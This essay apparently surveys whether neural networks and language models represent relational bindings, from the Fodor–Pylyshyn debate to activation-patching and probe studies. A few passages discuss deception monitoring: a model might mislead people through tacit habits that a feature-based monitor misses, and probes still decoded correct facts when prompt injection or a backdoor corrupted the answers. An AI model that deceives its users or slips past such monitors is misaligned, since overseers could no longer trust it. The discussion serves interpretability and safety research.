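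The connectionist machine has a node labelled "A and B" with connections to a node labelled "A" and a node labelled "B". When the first node is active, it activates the other two, but it doesn't contain them, even though its label contains theirs. Replacing all the labels with nonsense words wouldn't change how the connectionist machine runs, whereas changing the symbols on the tape would change what the Classical machine does.

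They conclude that diagrams of such networks are "not structural descriptions of mental representations; they're specifications of causal relations". An arrow from X to Y means that X sends activation to Y, and can't mean that X is part of Y or the subject of Y.

This is an early form of the objection to premise 3 of the circuits reply. The objection is that a relation between features need not be a relation between the things they represent. For example, a circuit might have a strong connection from "capybara" to "duck" only because the two animals often appear together in photographs.

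The warning about labels also applies to dictionary entries. If a researcher names two entries "duck on top" and "duck underneath", the labels share the word "duck", but finding out whether the entries themselves share anything requires examining the network.

However, two features that Fodor and Pylyshyn attributed to networks don't carry over to transformers. They argued that connections in a network cannot act as general-purpose pointers, which is largely right for networks with fixed connections. But an attention head can use the same weights to take information from the duck's position in one text and the capybara's in another, which is closer to following a pointer than to sending a signal down a fixed wire.

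They also argued that one can give a Classical machine more tape without changing its program, while giving a network more memory means adding units and therefore changing its connections. A transformer resembles the Classical machine here, because a longer text, up to the maximum length the transformer can handle, adds keys and values to its memory without changing its weights.

Their objection therefore applies most strongly to circuits made only of weights. An attention pattern is also a table of causal connections, but its entries can depend on who did what to whom in the current text.

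### Parts that one can recover but not point to

Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network could have structured representations, since one could build a Classical computer out of connectionist units. But the network would then be only the hardware running the Classical machine. This left connectionists with a dilemma, because a network without structured representations couldn't explain systematicity, and one with them seemed merely to implement what Fodor calls a language of thought, a system of mental symbols with its own grammar.

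Smolensky tried to escape the dilemma with tensor products, which represent fillers bound to roles without placing symbols side by side as in a sentence. He rejected both the view that symbols and networks are rivals and the view that networks merely implement symbols. He thought networks might help AI avoid the brittleness of symbolic programs.

In 1990 Fodor and the philosopher Brian McLaughlin replied that a tensor product doesn't have the parts it encodes. Aydede sets out their argument in *Language of Thought*. On their definition, a Classical part has to be present whenever the whole is, just as nobody can write "John loves Mary" without writing "Mary". A network that contains a tensor product contains only the final sum, and the vectors one would multiply and add to calculate it need not be active anywhere. Fodor and McLaughlin concluded that these vectors can't cause anything, so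 no process in the network can be sensitive to them.

A small example makes it easier to judge this objection. Let duck = (1, 0) and capybara = (0, 1), as before, but let the role "on top" be (1, 1) and the role "underneath" be (1, −1). The tensor products for the two scenes, written out as rows, are

duck on capybara: (1, 1, 1, −1)

capybara on duck: (1, −1, 1, 1)

The duck's vector, (1, 0), does not appear in these rows, because neither contains a zero. Fodor and McLaughlin are right that this part is not present the way "Mary" is present in the sentence.

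But a further unit that adds half of the first number to half of the second gets 1 in the first scene and 0 in the second, so it responds to a duck on top but not to one underneath. It does this in one step, without first reconstructing the duck's vector.

Fodor and McLaughlin could still object that the four numbers cause the response and that "duck on top" is only a convenient description of them, but the objection applies equally to any feature in superposition. Researchers accept such features if intervening on them has the expected effect on behaviour, and by that standard the parts of a tensor product can be real too. A defender of feature lists can hardly reject these parts for being spread over several units.

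Aydede notes that Fodor and McLaughlin weren't entirely consistent, since they also seemed willing to grant that tensor products have parts "in an extended sense". Their claim that only explicit parts can guide processing is empirical, and they supported it mainly by asking how else processing could work.

*Compositionality and the Explanation of Cognitive Processes* (van Gelder, 1989) gives a more general answer by distinguishing two ways of building a complex representation from parts. In a concatenative scheme, the whole contains an instance of every part, as "(P & Q)" contains "P". In a functional scheme, the whole need not contain its parts, as long as there are general and reliable processes for making it from them and for getting them back.

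The example is a code that the logician Kurt Gödel used to turn formulas into numbers. Suppose that the code for "not" is 3 and the code for "P" is 5. The code for "not P" is then

2³ × 3⁵ = 8 × 243 = 1944

The prime factors of 1944 are three 2s and five 3s, which give back "not" (3) and "P" (5), in that order. The reverse order would give 2⁵ × 3³ = 864. The code therefore preserves both the parts and their arrangement, even though neither is visible in the digits. As van Gelder puts it, "representations of structure need not be structured representations".

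This usefully corrects the binding critique. If a network used a purely functional scheme, a researcher who searched its activations for separate "duck" and "on top" signals might find neither and wrongly conclude that the network had not represented the relation.

The definition is too broad, though, for deciding what a network itself represents. A compressed file of "The duck is perched on the capybara" also counts as functionally compositional, because a standard program can unpack it. The structure matters only if something in the network uses it. Van Gelder makes the same point, and adds that connectionists had barely begun to build processes that use it.

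### Changing a sentence without unpacking it

Chalmers (1993), in *Connectionism and compositionality*, describes such a process, which turned active sentences, such as "John loves Michael", into passive ones, such as "Michael is loved by John". Each of the three slots (subject, verb and object) had five possible words, giving 125 active sentences and 125 passive ones.

The experiment used two networks. The first, of a type that Jordan Pollack invented, compressed each sentence into 13 numbers. It took in three words at a time, each represented by 13 numbers, passed these 39 numbers through a layer of 13 units, and learned to reproduce all 39 as its output. The 13 numbers in the middle layer then served as a code for all three words. Passive sentences have more words, so the network first compressed some of the words into a code, then used that code as one of the inputs to the next compression.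 After training on all 250 sentences, it could decode every one correctly.

The second network had 13 input, 13 hidden and 13 output units. It received the code for an active sentence and learned to produce the code for the matching passive sentence. Its inputs never included the separate words. Chalmers trained it on 75 randomly chosen pairs and tested it on the other 50. All 50 outputs decoded to the right passive sentence. A network trained in the opposite direction also scored 100%.

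If the second network had memorised 75 unrelated pairs, it should have done no better than chance on new ones. Chalmers concludes that it had become sensitive to the structure of the sentences, although none of its inputs or outputs contained separate parts to move around. Classical processing always begins by extracting such parts.

It may seem odd that a process could rearrange parts without separating them, but the duck and capybara vectors provide an example. To get from (1, 1, 1, −1) to (1, −1, 1, 1), a network only has to reverse the signs of the second and fourth numbers. This swaps the animals' places without calculating which animal is where. It also works for any other pair. If the animal on top has the vector (p, q) and the one underneath has (r, s), their tensor product is

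(p + r, p − r, q + s, q − s)

and reversing those two signs gives the tensor product for the same animals in the opposite places. The binding is in the four numbers, which change from scene to scene, while the operation that swaps the places is in the weights, which stay the same.

The experiment has limits. The first network had already learned to compress all 250 sentences, so the 50 test sentences were new only to the second network. With 75 random training examples out of 125, each word had also almost certainly appeared in every slot it could fill, so the test covered new combinations of familiar word–slot pairs but not words in new roles. Chalmers acknowledges that people don't need to hear more than half of the possible sentences before they can form a passive. The second network's 13 hidden units may also have partly separated the words on their own, since the claim that they did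 not is based on the network's design and not on a study of what those units did.

Chalmers also found a gap in the original argument. Fodor and Pylyshyn start with networks that have one node per concept and then assert that spreading each concept over many units makes no difference. If that were true, no network could have structured representations, not even one that implements a Classical computer. But they agree that a network can implement a Classical computer, so the step from single nodes to distributed patterns must fail. Chalmers suggests that it fails because a node is tied to one place, while a distributed pattern for "John" can change with John's role in the sentence.

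### Possible or guaranteed

Fodor and McLaughlin also wanted an explanation of why systematicity is a law. They objected that even if some networks are systematic, others are not, and nothing about networks in general explains why minds always are. One could just as easily wire a network so that it can represent "John loves the girl" if and only if it can represent something unrelated.

Chalmers replies that a brain with different wiring might not be systematic either, and nobody concludes from this that human systematicity is an accident. The question is whether normal development reliably produces the right kind of wiring. Hadley also finds the appeal to a law untenable. If it were sound, it would probably rule out every connectionist system anyone had proposed.

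For language models, we can partly answer the question about development if we ask about training instead. Nobody designed these models to treat a word similarly in different roles, yet McCoy and colleagues found shared structure in nearly every network they tested. Such structure tends to emerge in training but isn't guaranteed to.

The two sides never agreed on who had won. *On being systematically connectionist (1994)* found that no major defender of the Classical view had accepted that connectionists had met the challenge. Fodor (1997) still argued in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)* that Smolensky's solution didn't work, while Guarini defended it in *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture*. Aydede takes a position between them, arguing that if networks such as Chalmers's really have structured representations and processes that respond to the structure,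 then they have a language of thought, and whether the symbols are side by side is a detail of implementation.

For interpretability, it makes little difference whether such a network counts as Classical. Either way, its activations change when the words in a sentence change places, and its weights implement a process that responds to the change.

### Rules that a system follows without representing them

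A more radical reply is that the network may not need to represent the relation at all, though the views discussed so far assume that it does. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that a system can behave as if it had a piece of knowledge that no part of it expresses, and he called such knowledge "tacit representation".

Dennett's example is a chess program that, according to the designer of a rival program, thinks it should bring its queen out early. This description is useful to an opponent, who can expect to spend the game chasing the queen. But no line of the program contained such a rule, or anything equivalent to it, and the habit was a by-product of other computations.

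Some knowledge has to be built into the processing itself. Suppose a program chooses a move by consulting an internal picture of the board. It must still get from the picture to a move. If it does so by looking up a rule, it needs some way to apply that rule, and if applying every rule required looking up another, the process would never end. At some point the system must be built to act correctly without looking up a rule.

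Fodor and Pylyshyn agree with connectionists that rules can exist in the processing without being represented. Their Classical machine writes P whenever "P and Q" appears on its tape, but that rule isn't on the tape. They say explicitly that Classical theories don't require a mind to represent the rules it follows. They disagree with connectionists about what the rules apply to.

Dennett's idea suggests that interpretability researchers could look for circuits before features. They have tended to do the reverse, as Olah recommended. Perhaps circuits are more basic, and features are by-products that some circuits leave in the activations. A program that repeats a step ten times has to keep count, and the count means little to anyone who doesn't know about the loop. Likewise, some directions in a network might make sense only to someone who already understood the circuit that uses them, and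 some circuits might leave no recognisable feature at all.

This would support the circuits reply by making circuits more important, as the reply requires. But it would also weaken the reply, because if circuits come first, the vocabulary of features may be incomplete and impossible to understand on its own.

### How far the chess examples go

Whether tacit representation can help with the binding critique depends on what is supposed to be represented tacitly. The chess program's tendency to bring its queen out early is the same in every game, and so is the rule for how a knight moves. A network could follow that rule through a collection of circuits without having a feature for it. Both are stored know-how, so fixed weights are a sensible place to look for them.

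A white knight on g1 can normally jump to f3, unless a white piece is already there. Two positions that differ only in whether a white pawn is on f2 or f3 therefore have different legal moves. A chess network that gets the legal moves right in both can follow the knight's rule tacitly, but its state must include the pawn's position. Similarly, the activations in OthelloGPT encode the current board.

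A harder case is AlphaZero, the chess program from Google DeepMind, which combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. Suppose it examines thousands of continuations and prefers one move to another because the positions that follow it look better overall. This preference is specific to the current position, so it isn't a stored habit. Yet the reason for it may be spread over the whole search rather than contained in any single place in the system.

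This shows that even a fact about one particular input, such as the consequences of a position in AlphaZero, can be tacit, at least until the system works it out. But the position itself can't be tacit, because the search has to start from a record of where the pieces are. The search also generates new positions and scores as it runs.

Similarly, a language model that binds on demand can leave the relation between the duck and the capybara tacit until someone asks about it, but it must represent the words and their order explicitly. Tacit representation therefore accounts well for stored relations and operations. For a binding specific to the prompt, the model can delay computing it but can't move it into the weights.

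Tacit knowledge could also be a problem for a deception monitor. Animals do many things that increase their number of descendants without representing that as a goal. Similarly, a model might mislead people through many small habits without ever activating a feature for deception. A monitor that checked only for that feature would miss this behavior, but studying the model's circuits might reveal it.

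### Two tests for a represented relation

The dispute suggests two practical tests for any claim that a network represents who is on top of whom, and both apply whether or not the network counts as Classical.

One approach is to recover the parts and check that the network uses them. The first step follows van Gelder's definition, which requires a general process that takes the network's state and returns the animal in each role. The second follows Fodor and McLaughlin's demand that the parts cause something. A researcher can change the component for "duck on top" to "hen on top", leave everything else unchanged, and ask the network about the scene. If it now answers that the hen is on top and the capybara is still underneath, the component has the effect it should have. Decoding alone would not be enough, because a powerful decoder can compute the relation itself.

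The other test is whether one process serves all fillers. A network could have a separate, unrelated feature for every scene, such as one for "duck on capybara" and another for "hen on capybara". A researcher with a long enough table could decode these features, and swapping one for another would change the network's answers correctly. The network would therefore pass the recovery test even though it only had a list of whole scenes. A researcher can detect this only by leaving some pairings out when fitting the decoder or the edit, then checking whether the same procedure works on them. Reversing two signs in the tensor product passes because it swaps any pair of animals, whereas a table with one entry per pair fails on any pair it doesn't contain.

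The difficulty of this test depends on which combinations are left out of training. Chalmers's network passed for new combinations of familiar words in familiar slots. A stronger version uses a word in a role that it never filled in training. Phillips (2000), in *Constituent similarity and systematicity*, argues that standard networks can't achieve this strong form of systematicity if each item is a separate input and output unit. On the input side, if the hen was never on top during training, the unit for "hen on top" was never active, so no training example affected the weights that lead from it. The network can do better only if the hen's pattern overlaps with those of other animals, so that what it learned about ducks on top also affects hens.

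Ordinary words that never filled a given role in a large language model's training text are hard to find. Researchers can withhold word-role pairings from their decoder, as McCoy and colleagues did, but this tests whether the model's code is regular, not whether the model can handle a pairing it has never seen. Made-up facts about made-up people come closer to testing how it handles new pairings.

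## Where language models keep bindings: intervention experiments

A language model reads "Alice lives in the capital of France. Bob lives in the capital of Thailand." When someone asks which city Bob lives in, it answers Bangkok. The weights contain the fact that Bangkok is Thailand's capital, but nothing about where this Bob lives, so that pairing must be in the activations. Researchers look for it by transplanting activations from one run of the model into another:

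1. Run the model on the text about Alice and Bob, and save its activations.
2. Run it on a second text with other people and countries, for example one that has Italy in place of France.
3. Return to the first run and replace the activations at "France" with those at "Italy", leaving the other tokens alone.
4. Ask about Alice and Bob.

If the model now puts Alice in Rome and still puts Bob in Bangkok, the activations at "France" determined which country went with Alice. If the answers don't change, the model gets that information from somewhere else. The weights stay the same, so any change in the answers comes from the transplanted activations.

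Activations at later tokens can depend on those at earlier ones, so a transplant at "France" could also alter the activations at "Bob". Some researchers allow this so they can follow information through the network. Others freeze the activations at later tokens, which shows what information each token stores but not how it got there.

### Identifier vectors

The first well-known intervention experiments on binding took the second approach. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, worked mainly with a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model. Transplanting a country changed the answer for one person but not the other, as in the example. They then altered the position information as if the two countries had swapped places. The answers hardly changed, so they didn't simply depend on which country was nearest to each name.

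They proposed that the model adds an identifier vector to each item, and that both items in a pair get matching identifiers:

activation at "Bob" = f(Bob) + b(2)

activation at "Thailand" = g(Thailand) + c(2)

Here f and g represent the items themselves, and b(2) and c(2) mark them as belonging to the second pair. Feng and Steinhardt measured the difference c(2) − c(1) by averaging the activations of countries in second place over 500 texts and subtracting the average for countries in first place. The countries varied at random, so their g vectors cancelled out. Nobody can measure c(2) alone, because adding any fixed vector to every c and subtracting it from every g leaves the sums unchanged.

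Adding this difference to "France" and subtracting it from "Thailand" should exchange the identifiers, so that Alice lives in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. The model gave the original answers at least 99% of the time before the exchange and at most 3% of the time afterwards. Exchanging the identifiers of the two names instead had the same effect. Exchanging both pairs of identifiers brought accuracy back to at least 97%, which would be hard to explain if the interventions had merely damaged the activations. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

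The averaging also implies that, at least in these texts, "second pair" has much the same vector each time. Wattenberg and Viégas worried that a network might choose new identifiers for each text, which would hide them from dictionary learning. If the model had done that here, the average difference would have been close to zero and adding it would have had no effect. Because the vector is consistent, a dictionary might contain an entry for it, and a researcher who saw that entry active at both "Bob" and "Thailand" could work out that they go together.

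The identifiers do well on both tests from the older dispute, recovering parts that the network uses and finding one process for all fillers. Researchers can change the pairing without changing the people or the countries, and the model's answers follow. The same vectors also work in different kinds of text. In texts with three people and three countries, Feng and Steinhardt erased the identifiers and put back differences measured on other tasks:

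| Source of the identifier vectors | Accuracy on people and countries |
|---|---|
| The same task | 88% |
| Texts that list all the people before any of the countries | 87% |
| A task about fruits | 80% |
| Coloured shapes | 71% |
| Biographies | 47% |
| Random vectors | 31% |

Guessing would score 33%. Vectors measured on coloured shapes therefore supply much of the information the model needs to match people to where they live, which would be impossible if it had an unrelated feature for every pairing. The weakest source, biographies, was the only task with attributes several tokens long, while the others used single-token items. None of the texts had more than a few pairs. Feng and Steinhardt also found a question-answering task in which the model seemed to attach the attribute directly to the entity instead of using identifiers.

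These activations all come from the text before the question. In these models a token can't read later tokens, so the vector at "Thailand" is the same whatever the question is. The model therefore forms the identifiers before it reads the question. To answer, it still has to match Bob's identifier with Thailand's. Feng and Steinhardt suggested that certain attention heads make this comparison, but they did not test any heads.

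### Reading whole propositions

If matching identifiers mark a pair, a researcher should be able to read the pair without asking the model a question. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2025), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, built probes that do this. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the steps for a text in which Greg lives in Italy. One probe finds the names in the activations, and another finds the countries. A binding probe then checks which name and country have similar values in the "binding subspace", the part of the activations that contains the identifiers. Greg and Italy match, so the output is LivesIn(Greg, Italy).

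Feng and colleagues trained the probes only on simple English templates, but the probes also worked on texts rewritten as short stories or translated into Spanish. When a malicious instruction in the prompt, a backdoor from training, or gender bias made the model's answers differ from the text, the propositions that the probes decoded from the activations were still correct. This is the most useful result in the early work for monitoring, since it means that a model can have the right binding in its activations and still give the wrong answer.

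The method can find only what its designers prepared it to find. The 2024 version of *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* describes the tests as a closed world with a limited set of relations and properties. According to *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the method still goes some way towards overcoming the limits of earlier probes for propositions, which were far from able to find propositions nobody had anticipated.

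A shared identifier shows only that two tokens belong together, which is enough for WorksAs(Greg, nurse) because only one of the two is a person. In a relation such as deceiving, either the assistant or the user could fill either role, as could the duck or the capybara, so a monitor would need to recover each item's role as well as the pairing.

### Three ways to find the answer

Texts with two or three pairs are easy, but order identifiers become unreliable in longer lists. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested lists of up to 20 pairs or triples. They transplanted the activations at the last token of the prompt, after the question. At that point, the model has collected the information it needs to find the answer but has not yet retrieved it.

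Their prompts came in pairs, designed so that different kinds of information would lead to different answers. For example, the first prompt might be "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?" The second might be "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?" Transplanting the last token's vector from the second run into the first gives four possible outcomes:

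| What the model uses from the transplanted vector | Answer in the first prompt |
|---|---|
| The position of the right clause (second) | jam |
| The word in the question (Ann) | ale |
| A pointer to the answer (pie) | pie |
| Nothing | tea |

Gur-Arieh and colleagues call the first three mechanisms positional, lexical and reflexive, and they found all three. In Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, the positional mechanism dominated for clauses near the beginning or end of a 20-clause list, but accounted for only about 20% of the answers for clauses in the middle. Many of the other answers came from clauses near the right position, as if the model's position signal were imprecise.

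The other two mechanisms fill this gap, and which one does so depends on word order within the clause. To answer "What does Tim love?", the model can look for a token whose vector carries "Tim". The vector at "tea" can carry it, because "tea" comes after "Tim". This is the lexical mechanism, and it dominates when the answer is the last item in its clause. To answer "Who loves tea?", the model can't use the same method, because it processed "Tim" before "tea" appeared, so the vector at "Tim" can't carry "tea". It first has to get a pointer to "Tim" some other way and then use it to fetch the name. This reflexive mechanism dominates when the answer comes first. When the answer is the middle item of three, the model uses both.

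Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested whether the supposed pointer to "pie" was just the answer "pie", which the model had already found. They changed the second prompt so that its answer, "cod", did not appear in the first. If the vector contained the answer, transplanting it should make the model output "cod". It did not, but transplanting the vector from one layer later did. So the earlier layer held a pointer, which could not retrieve "cod" from a prompt that lacked the word, and the later layer held the word itself.

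They combined the mechanisms in a formula for the score of clause i:

Yᵢ = w_pos · N(i; p, σ²) + w_lex · [i = l] + w_ref · [i = r]

The positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to clauses p, l and r, respectively. N is a bell curve centered on p, and its width σ is greatest when p is in the middle of the list. The terms in square brackets equal 1 for the named clause and 0 for every other. The weights w_lex and w_ref also vary with position. The formula's predicted probabilities had a similarity of about 0.95 to the model's, where 1 means identical. A formula with only an exact position scored 0.44, lower than the 0.50 for treating all clauses as equally likely.

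Gur-Arieh and colleagues found the same pattern in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on two tasks, and ran all ten of their tasks on two of the models. When they inserted sentences such as "this is a known fact" between the clauses, the formula's broad pattern persisted at first. With 10,000 tokens of this filler, the lexical mechanism was weaker and positions in the first half of the text were very vague. This may help explain why models often overlook material in the middle of long documents. However, the texts were still templates, and the filler added nothing else to track.

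These mechanisms would look different in a feature list. The lexical one relies on the vector at "tea" containing something about Tim, which an echo feature such as "Tim, earlier in this clause" could represent. The positional one relies on order, which might appear as "fourth clause". Neither mechanism requires a feature for the pair "Tim loves tea". But a researcher who found only one of these signals could predict the model's answers well in some parts of a text and badly in others.

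### A grid of people and relations

In all of this work, an order identifier has only one number, which marks the pair. Real text often gives several facts about each person. In *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui study texts such as "Sean comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm. Jose comes from Austin and lives in Berlin." They give each city two numbers, one for the person and one for the relation. Phoenix is (1, 1), Perm is (1, 2), Austin is (2, 1) and Berlin is (2, 2).

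In a middle layer of Llama3-8B and of Qwen3-8B, two to five directions in the activations at the cities were enough to fit these numbers almost perfectly. Plotted along the best two directions, the cities form a rough grid, with people along one axis and relations along the other.

Dai and colleagues then tested whether the models use the grid. They asked questions in the form "given like Sean to Perm, Jose to?", which don't name the relation. The model has to infer from "Perm" that the second relation is meant, combine this with Jose's number, and find the city at (2, 2). For a point p on the grid, they moved the vector h at "Berlin" towards p with the formula

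h* = h + αWᵀ(p − Wh)

where W calculates the vector's place on the grid and α sets how far it moves. The rest of the vector stays as it was. "Berlin" scored highest as an answer while its vector was in its own cell, and its score declined smoothly as the vector moved away. Disturbing the vectors along the grid's directions caused many errors, while random directions had little effect.

Moving the vector at "Perm" in the question one step along the relation axis made the model favour the city for Jose's next relation, and moving the vector at "Jose" along the other axis made it favour the next person's city. Each edit changed one part of the binding and kept the other, as the test of recoverable parts requires.

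The relation number is closer to a real role than a text position would be. Dai and colleagues reordered the later people's cities in the text, so that for Jose it might mention Berlin before Austin. The number still mostly followed the relation rather than the new order. Relations with similar meanings, such as "works as" and "serves as", also had similar places on the grid.

It is less clear whether a single process covers different subjects. Directions learned from texts about one subject often worked poorly for decoding the numbers in texts about another. The fit improved after Dai and colleagues shifted the activations to account for the change of subject. But their formula calculates a separate shift for each cell, which almost guarantees that each cell's average ends up in the right place. A single shift that worked for all cells would be much stronger evidence of a shared grid.

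The grid is present at "Berlin" before the question, but the combination of Jose with the second relation appears only at the end of the question. The study doesn't identify which attention heads combine them. Its texts are artificial, although a language model rewrote some of them to sound more natural. Dai and colleagues found the signal in a collection of real documents when passages resembled their training examples.

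### Following a chain of assignments

A network that someone trains from scratch on one task is easier to take apart. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a transformer with 38 million parameters on short programs. Sixteen lines each give a variable either a digit or the value of another variable, and the last line asks for one variable's value. Three of the lines might be

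b = 8

q = b

z = q

If the last line is a query for z, the network has to trace z to q, q to b and b to 8. The other lines contain chains that lead elsewhere.

The network learned in three stages. At first it learned only to answer with a digit, and was right about 12% of the time. Then accuracy jumped to 56%, because the network learned to answer with a digit from the first or second line, which is often where long chains start. Much later, accuracy rose above 99.9% as the network learned to follow the chain. However, the network kept the earlier shortcut and used the general method only where the shortcut gave the wrong answer.

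To trace the general method, Wu and colleagues changed the 8 to another digit in a second copy of the program and transplanted activations from that copy into the original. In early layers, the answer changed when they transplanted activations at the "8". In later layers, this happened at the "b" in "q = b", then at the "q" in "z = q", and finally at the end of the program. The value moves along the chain, and the network uses the residual stream at each of these tokens as a memory location.

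Attention heads move it. Two heads in layers 6 and 7 carry out most of the first step, three heads in layers 7 to 9 carry out the second and third, and three in layer 11 bring the value to the output. One of the heads in layer 8 takes part in both the second and third steps, using the same weights each time but copying from whichever line the current program requires. The circuits reply is right that the rule "look up the variable on the right-hand side" is in the weights, but the fact that q is 8 in this program is in the vectors that the heads read and write.

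Wu and colleagues also found one small set of directions for digits and another for variable names. Swapping only the digit part between two programs changed the answer as expected 92% of the time, and swapping only the name part did so 87% of the time. They trained another network without 10% of the combinations of variable and digit, and it did about as well on these as the original network. The original also followed chains of up to 13 steps, though the training chains had at most four. (Both shortcuts and accuracy break down more quickly when the answer is on the first line.) Unlike the shortcut, the general method therefore passes the test of using one process for all fillers.

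Wu and colleagues used a linear probe to try to read the current values of all the variables at the end of each line. Even in the best layer, the probe got only 31% of the assigned variables right and recovered the complete list 9% of the time. They suggest that the network tracks only the bindings it needs.

That can't be the whole explanation, because the variable the network needs isn't specified until the last line. The vector at "q = b" is the same for every question, so if it contains the value 8, the network stored it there whether or not the question would require it. A simpler possibility is that the network stores each line's result at that line, and no single token holds all of them. A probe that looks for the full list in one vector would then fail even though the network had done much of the computation before the question appeared.

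### When objects change boxes

In a program, each new assignment comes with new tokens in which the network can store the result. Updating an earlier binding is harder. Suppose Box R contains the rabbit, Box S the sock and Box T the toy, and someone swaps the contents of R and S. A transformer can't change its vectors at "Box R" and "rabbit", since those tokens came before the swap. It can store the new arrangement at a later token, or it can store the swap itself and apply it when someone asks about a box.

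Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, tested these two possibilities in two Gemma and two Llama models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. They transplanted activations from a prompt with a different arrangement, at the full stop after the swap or at the colon after "Answer". If the model had already computed the new arrangement by the full stop, the first transplant should have changed the answers for all three boxes, but it had only a limited effect, mainly on one box. The second transplant had a stronger and more consistent effect on all three. The model also retrieved "sock" from where the text first mentioned it, rather than from an updated entry for Box R.

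So the original pairs keep their identifiers, and the model applies the swap to the question. With the boxes numbered from 0, it converts "Box R, identifier 0" into "identifier 1" and then finds the object with identifier 1, the sock. The state before the question contains the original bindings and some information about the swap. Together these determine the current arrangement, but the model hasn't computed it yet.

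Oh and Demberg also looked for the heads responsible. In Gemma2-9B, 38 of the 672 attention heads were enough to get 89% of the answers right, compared with 100% for the whole model and 34% for random sets of the same size. In the other three models, between 40 and 83 heads achieved between 71% and 91%. (The 71% was for the smallest Llama, which didn't do better with all its heads.)

One group of these heads seems to select the address from which the model fetches the answer. When Oh and Demberg transplanted only this group's attention pattern from a prompt in which the boxes had the opposite order, the score for "rabbit" rose by 6.79, because "rabbit" was now at the selected address. In a control where only the objects differed, the score for the other prompt's object rose by 0.26, so the pattern specifies the address rather than the object stored there.

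They then shifted the identifiers inside the heads' queries and keys. In Gemma2-9B, shifting the query from one identifier to another redirected the group's attention in 47% of cases, and shifting the keys did so in 31%. Shifting both together should cancel out, and the rate fell to 12%, compared with 6% for a random shift. This supports the idea that heads match identifiers, which Feng and Steinhardt had only suggested. The evidence was much weaker in Gemma3-12B. In the Llama models, the keys mattered far more than the queries, and the shifts did not cancel out. The identifiers may differ in form between models, or they may not be the simple directions that the test relies on.

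All the objects in this study were single tokens, and the main experiments had only one swap. According to Oh and Demberg, their circuit may also leave out backup heads that do the same job.

Tang and colleagues used longer stories, in which someone puts objects in boxes, removes them and moves them. They trained one set of probes to read the contents of every box from the last token, and another to read only the contents of the box in the question. In CodeLlama-13B, the first set located fewer than 30% of the objects in the story, while the second was right nearly 90% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. The first set is open to the same objection as Wu and colleagues' probes, because the model could keep the information somewhere other than the last token. But Tang and colleagues also failed to find updated contents at the words that describe each change.

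Tang and colleagues show how a model can get the right answer without the right binding. After "Remove the jar from Box 2", a probe could decode from the vectors at both "jar" and "2" that the jar was no longer in Box 2. Erasing this information at "2" did not change the model's output, but erasing it at "jar" made the model list the jar again. So the model used a cruder tag at "jar", meaning roughly "don't mention the jar", rather than the specific fact about Box 2 that the probe could decode at "2".

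This finding led Tang and colleagues to predict mistakes that the usual tests would miss, since those tests never have two objects with the same name. The table gives the share of cases in which the model wrongly left the object out:

| Story | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Someone "removes" the hat from a box that does not contain it, and the question is about the box that does | 84% | 49% |
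| Two boxes each contain a pill, someone removes one, and the question is about the other | 56% | 27% |
| Someone removes the peach from one box and puts it in another | 62% | 1% |

Erasing the tag corrected 59% to 74% of the mistakes in the first two kinds of story. It helped less with the third, where the model also has to keep the two events in order.

The experiments suggest that these models mark the original pairs while they read, but often don't work out the effects of later changes until someone asks. A deception monitor that reads a model's state halfway through a conversation could therefore find an accurate record of who said what, but an outdated one of who now believes what. However, the models in these box experiments are much weaker than current frontier models. A model that reasons in writing before it answers can also store each update in new tokens, as the program network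 does.

### New names and reversed roles

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) tested more directly whether identifiers work for any filler. They trained small networks on sequences like "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the right continuation is "tall". The sequences used arbitrary tokens in place of these words, and each sequence paired the tokens differently.

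The researchers calculated the average vector at the last token for questions about the first pair and for questions about the second. They then subtracted one average from the vector at that token and added the other. If the network uses identifiers, its answer should flip from "tall" to "friendly". They calculated the averages with half of the names and tested them on the other half, and the answer flipped in 100% of cases. The identifiers therefore did not depend on the particular names. However, the network had seen the test names in training, so they were new only to the intervention.

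The result depended on how varied the training data was. With a vocabulary of only five tokens, the exchange flipped 23% of the answers. When Li and Webb trained a network on data in which each token was always a name or always an attribute, then reversed these roles in the test, the rate also fell, to 44%.

Li and Webb examined this second effect more closely with a simpler task. In "hen goat hen, duck cow", the first item returns at the end, so the answer is "duck". In "hen goat goat, duck cow", the second item returns, so the answer is "cow". They swapped the average vectors for the two rules at the third token. With a vocabulary of 100 tokens, the networks learned to answer new sequences correctly, but the swap flipped only 5% of the answers. With 500 tokens or more, it flipped nearly all of them. So a network can get every answer right, even for new combinations, without the general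 process its success suggests. The networks with small vocabularies also developed that process after much more training.

In the hardest version, each token appeared in only one role during training, and the test put it in the other. This is the strong form of systematicity that Phillips discussed. Networks with 100 tokens failed, but networks with large vocabularies succeeded. This success is consistent with Phillips's argument, because these networks represent each token as a pattern over many units rather than giving it its own unit.

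For the two-pair task, Li and Webb found that the transformer looks up the identifier in its first layer, mainly with two heads, and that heads in several later layers fetch the attribute. They also trained a plain MLP, which receives the whole sequence at once, and the exchange again flipped 100% of the answers. An MLP has no attention, so heads are not necessary, and the binding must be in the network's ordinary activations. Li and Webb do not yet know how the MLP uses the identifier to find the right attribute, and they point out that large models, whose training is far more varied, may develop these mechanisms differently.

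## Whether circuit diagrams show relations

Each of those experiments began with a guess about how a model might store a binding. The circuits reply needs a more general way to draw the circuit that a model uses on any prompt and read the relations from the drawing. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced such a method, which produces drawings called attribution graphs, and applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku and a smaller 18-layer model.

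### How to build an attribution graph

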